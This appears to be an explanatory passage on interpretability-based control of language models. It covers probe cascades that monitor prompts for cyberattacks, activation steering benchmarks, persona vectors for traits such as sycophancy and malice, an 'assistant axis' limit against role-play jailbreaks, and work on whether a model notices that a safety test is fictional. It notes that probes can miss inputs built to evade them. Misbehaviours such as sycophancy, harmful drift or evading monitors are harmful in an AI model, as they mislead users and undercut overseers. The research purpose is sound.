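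In a *cascade*, the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the uncertain ones. Passing about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either Flash or the probe alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can outperform Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost.

A second opinion is especially useful because attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and the selected probe performs as it did on short prompts. In a million requests, it would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks but also flag about 7,000 harmless requests. Only about 1.3% of the flagged requests would be attacks, so blocking all flagged requests would mostly affect legitimate users.

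These findings informed the probes that Google now uses in its Gemini products. The study covers what users send but not what the model writes, and it tests the probes mainly on cyberattacks. Like other monitors, probes can also miss inputs optimised to evade them.

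## Steering behaviour through internal structures

Monitoring probes read a model's activations and leave them unchanged. Steering usually adds a multiple of a vector to them:

h_new = h + αv

Here v is the direction for a behaviour, and α sets the sign and strength of the steering. The user has to choose α and the layer and tokens at which to steer, and poor choices can make the model worse without producing the behaviour.

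### Choosing the layer, tokens and strength

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, made these choices systematically for four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study covered seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each vector was the difference between the mean activation for answers that showed the behaviour and the mean activation for answers that showed its opposite.

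To choose where to steer, Raj tested every layer at strengths (α) of −1 and 1, then tested strengths from −2 to 2 on the nine layers around the best one. In a 32-layer model, this means about 120 settings for each behaviour. The best layers were 35–52% of the way through the two Llama models and Mistral, but 63–70% of the way through Qwen2.5, so a depth that works well in one model may not suit another.

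Raj applied steering only from the start of the answer, so it did not affect how the model processed the question. Other researchers steer at every token, including those in the prompt.

A value of α is hard to interpret by itself because the typical length of an activation differs between layers and models. Raj therefore also reports the relative strength, which is the length of the added vector divided by the average length of an activation. For example, adding a vector of length 20 to activations with an average length of 200 gives a relative strength of 0.1.

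*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured how steering strength affects a model's answers. Models were steered towards a concept while following unrelated instructions, and a language model judged the answers. With every method, stronger steering made the answers steadily less relevant to the instruction. In earlier layers, it made the concept more prominent only up to a point, after which the concept became less prominent, whereas in later layers the concept generally kept becoming more prominent.

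### Adding, removing and limiting

Adding a vector is one of several ways to steer a model. Suppose v has length one, and two tokens have readings of 1 and 4 along it. The table shows how three interventions change those readings.

| Intervention | New activation | New readings |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the vector at strength 3 | h + 3v | 4 and 7 |
| Removing the direction | h − (h·v)v | 0 and 0 |
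| Setting a minimum of 3 | h + max(0, 3 − h·v)v | 3 and 4 |

Adding a direction to the activations shifts every token equally, even those that already express the behaviour strongly. Removing the direction erases the differences between tokens along it, so later layers cannot use the information it carried. Limiting the activation along the direction changes only tokens outside the permitted range, which should reduce side effects when most tokens are already within it.

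With an SAE, researchers can also *clamp* a latent, which means fixing its strength at a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do this by changing the latent's strength in the code, decoding, and adding back the original reconstruction error. Everything else cancels, which leaves

h_new = h + (α − z)d

where z is the latent's original strength and d is its decoder direction. Clamping to 5 therefore adds 4d to a token where the latent had strength 1, but only 1d where it had strength 4.

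### AxBench and the prompting baseline

Most earlier evaluations of steering compared a few methods on small sets of tasks. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues tested about a dozen methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from automatically generated labels of SAE latents, and gave the supervised methods 144 examples per concept, half containing the concept and half without it.

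For the steering test, each model answered ten general instructions per concept at 14 strengths. The researchers used five instructions to choose the strength and the other five for the final score. The judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

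An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0. A fluent answer that ignores the concept therefore scores 0, as does an incoherent answer about it.

The main baseline was a prompt. A language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. The table gives scores averaged over both models, along with the AUC for detecting the concept in text.

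| Method | Steering, 0 to 2 | Detection, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent that best separates the examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one vector both to detect a concept and to make suitable answers more likely. It came close to prompting on the smaller model but not on the larger one, where prompting's score rose to about 1.07 and ReFT-r1 scored at most 0.63.

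SAEs did worse than a simple difference of means at both detection and steering. Their steering score was 0.165, equivalent to one perfect answer in twelve and zero on the rest. The linear probe was almost the best detector but one of the worst ways to steer, which again shows that detection and steering need different vectors. Choosing SAE latents by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score.

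The comparison only partly separates internal methods from ordinary ones, because LoReFT, which Wu and colleagues count as fine-tuning, trains a change to the activations and leaves the weights alone. Its score suggests that changing activations can work well if training optimises the change for the model's output. The test also suits prompting, because chat models have learned to follow requests such as "mention baseball". The SAE scores depend on automatic labels, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge are often shallow.

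### Later attempts to close the gap

Some of the SAEs' poor performance came from the choice of latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that promote it in the output, and finds that few latents do both. Keeping only latents with a strong effect on the output nearly tripled the SAE scores on AxBench. At layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, SAEs then did best among the methods that use internal representations, and at layer 20 they reached 90.7% of the best method's score.

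Jørgensen and Hansen attributed the weaker earlier results of SAE steering to the latents' labels. They instead labelled latents with the tags that people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For example, a latent active mostly on posts tagged "baseball" received that label. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. With these changes, SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B came close to the published LoRA score, but prompting still did better.

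That result applies to hand-picked latents, because the method keeps only the 50 best matches from each forum. The labels also became simpler, which helped prompting as well. The paper is titled *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, but Jørgensen and Hansen call latent steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

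Other methods vary the push from token to token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, train steering to imitate the effect of a prompt, with a gate that sets the strength for each token from its activation. The version that steers every layer, A-PSR, beats prompting on AxBench's own overall score, according to Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*

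Yang and colleagues then built SteerScope, a benchmark that compares 23 steering methods on the same two Gemma models and tracks eleven side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. The table gives some results for Gemma-2-2B on open-ended instructions. The gains and losses are changes from the unsteered model on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, four other languages |
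|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

HyperSteer uses a separate network to generate a steering vector from a description of the concept. Like the difference-of-means method, it expressed the concept about as well in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English, but its answers followed the instruction much less closely. A developer who tested only the target behaviour in a new language would miss this.

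On both models, any activation steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also had more side effects on average. For A-PSR on Gemma-2-9B, the average loss was 12% of each measure's range. This average weights all eleven measures equally, so someone who cares about only two or three might prefer a different method. Yang and colleagues also steered layer 20 in both models for every single-layer method, though Raj's results suggest that the best layer varies. Even so, SteerScope confirms AxBench's main finding with newer methods and a much broader set of tests. Both benchmarks use Gemma 2 models from 2024, so they don't show how the methods compare on current frontier models.

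### Damage that the tuning tests miss

A developer might try to prevent the side effects of steering by limiting how much ability the model may lose. Raj chose the steering strength that changed behaviour the most while keeping the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning within a set limit. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the loss had to fall within this limit. Raj then tested the chosen settings on new questions.

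With a limit of one percentage point, not steering was the best choice in 32 of 56 cases. Of the settings chosen in the other 24 cases, only nine kept their effect and stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 did. Sampling error accounts for some of the failures at the one-point limit. If steering changes 2.5% of answers from right to wrong and another 2.5% from wrong to right, the margin of error on 1,500 questions is about 1.1 points, which is larger than the limit.

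On two-option questions, the settings that Raj chose raised the average probability of the intended option by 12.4 percentage points, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. But the three-point limit applied only to the three benchmarks, and accuracy on school mathematics problems, which were not among them, fell by 10.2 points on average. Because Raj used only 64 of these problems, the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases.

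Success on two-option questions also didn't guarantee success in open-ended answers. The table gives average ratings from 0 to 4 for how strongly the answers showed each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Not steered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended, but steering towards refusal didn't increase refusal, and steering away from hallucination slightly increased it. Some steered Llama 3.1 answers went on without ending, and Raj left these out of the ratings. One language model rated the answers to 24 prompts per behaviour, and its ratings weren't checked against human judgment, so the small differences may not be reliable.

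Testing is the only dependable way to find the side effects of steering, because comparing the behaviours' vectors in advance predicts them only weakly. Raj found a rank correlation of 0.29 between the cosine similarity of two behaviours' vectors and how much steering one behaviour raised the other. The size of the similarity, ignoring its sign, barely predicted the size of the effect.

### Persona vectors

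In 2025, Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, applied the difference of means to character traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, and called the results persona vectors. In their method, a language model turns a plain-language description of a trait into pairs of opposing system prompts, questions that could bring out the trait, and instructions for a judge. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the judge checks which answers show the trait. The researchers then take the difference between the average activations for answers that show the trait and those that don't.

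Nobody has to write examples, so researchers can repeat the process for many traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a later project that extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the five main dimensions psychologists use to describe personality, and successfully combined them to control several traits at once. Hewitt's experiments show, however, that two vectors do not always combine as predictably.

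The same vector has several uses:

- **Monitoring.** The reading along the vector just before an answer gives an early sign of whether the answer will show the trait. Chen and colleagues found this more reliable for large shifts, such as those caused by a system prompt, than for subtle ones.
- **Suppression.** Subtracting the vector while the model runs weakens a trait that fine-tuning has introduced.
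- **Screening.** Developers can estimate before fine-tuning which examples will push the model towards a trait.
- **Prevention.** Developers can add the vector during fine-tuning to stop the model from acquiring the trait.

Screening compares each answer in the training data with the answer that the model would have given itself:

difference = (activation for training answer − activation for model's own answer)·v

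Suppose one training answer has a reading of 5 along the sycophancy vector, and the model's own answer to the same question has a reading of 4. Another training answer has a reading of only 4, but the model's own answer has a reading of 0. The differences are 1 and 4, so the second example would teach the model more sycophancy, even though its answer has the lower reading. Comparing the two answers accounts for questions that produce high readings whatever the answer is. However, it takes extra compute, because the model has to generate an answer to every question in the dataset.

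Prevention adds the unwanted trait's vector, v, during training, which sounds backwards. Suppose that fitting the training answers requires a reading of 3 along v, and the model's normal reading is 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce the 3. If the developers add 3v throughout training, the activations already have the right reading, so fitting the answers doesn't require changing the weights in that direction. When the developers stop adding the vector, the reading returns to 0.

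Concept ablation fine-tuning has a similar aim but removes the direction during training instead of adding it. Either method can fail if the trait also involves directions outside v.

An important advantage of prevention over suppression is that the finished model runs without any intervention. Chen and colleagues found that the more strongly they subtracted a vector from a fine-tuned model, the lower it scored on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Steering during training preserved more of the model's general ability. Their experiments used small open models. The developer also has to name the trait beforehand, so prevention would not have helped with emergent misalignment before anyone knew that narrow training could cause it.

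### Keeping a model close to its assistant character

Some failures change a model's whole character rather than one trait. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues had several open models play hundreds of roles and compared the resulting activations. The main direction of variation, which they called the assistant axis, ran from roles that resemble a helpful assistant, such as a consultant, to mystical or theatrical ones.

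A model's position on the axis can change during a conversation without anyone trying to attack it. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding but drifted away when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature. Models that had drifted were more likely to give harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues set a minimum reading rather than pushing every activation towards the assistant end, which would also affect conversations that had not drifted. They used the same kind of formula as the third intervention in the earlier table. If v points towards the assistant end and the minimum is 3, a token with a reading of 5 stays unchanged, and a token with a reading of 1 moves up to 3. They reported that this reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a character, with little or no loss on the ability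 tests they used.

If developers set the minimum at the 25th percentile of readings in normal conversations, the intervention will change a quarter of normal tokens, although many of them only slightly. A lower minimum changes fewer normal tokens but allows more drift. The limit could also interfere with legitimate requests. For example, a novelist who wants a convincing villain is asking the model to leave its assistant character for a while.

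### Training what a model would say if interrupted

Counterfactual reflection training tries to change a model's internal reasoning without adding a vector. Anthropic used it to make Claude Haiku 4.5 more honest, training the model only on the reflections it gave when someone interrupted a task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* claims that a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say. The method follows from this claim, because if it is right, developers could change what a model thinks in a situation by changing what it would say about that situation if asked.

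The training doesn't include examples of the model finishing the task honestly. When the model later works without interruption, its tendency to state ethical principles if asked should bring those principles into its J-space, where they can influence what it does.

In the tests about fabricated software bugs, removing the related J-lens vectors reversed about 83% of the improvement. This is good evidence about how the training worked on those tests, but the evidence from the test about deceptive instructions is weaker. The method also depends on the J-space, so it may do little about habits that bypass the J-space.

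### When steering is worth using

A prompt is the sensible default for making a chat model write about a topic or adopt a tone. Prompting had a better balance of effect and side effects than steering on both Gemma models, and anyone can write a prompt without access to activations or a search over layers and strengths. Steering takes less computation than a long prompt only once it is set up. Adding a vector then takes almost none, while the model has to process the prompt with every request.

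Steering is more useful when an instruction would defeat its own purpose. Telling a model that a safety test is real might make it more suspicious, whereas researchers could remove the representations of "fake" and "fictional" from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations without mentioning the test. Some loss of fluency is also acceptable in such an experiment if the researchers check that the loss does not explain the result.

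In a product, limiting activations and steering during training look more promising than constantly pushing activations. A limit leaves most activations unchanged if the developer sets it well, and steering during training means nothing has to be added afterwards. Developers still need to compare either method with a well-written prompt or ordinary fine-tuning, using open-ended answers and abilities that they didn't use to choose the settings.
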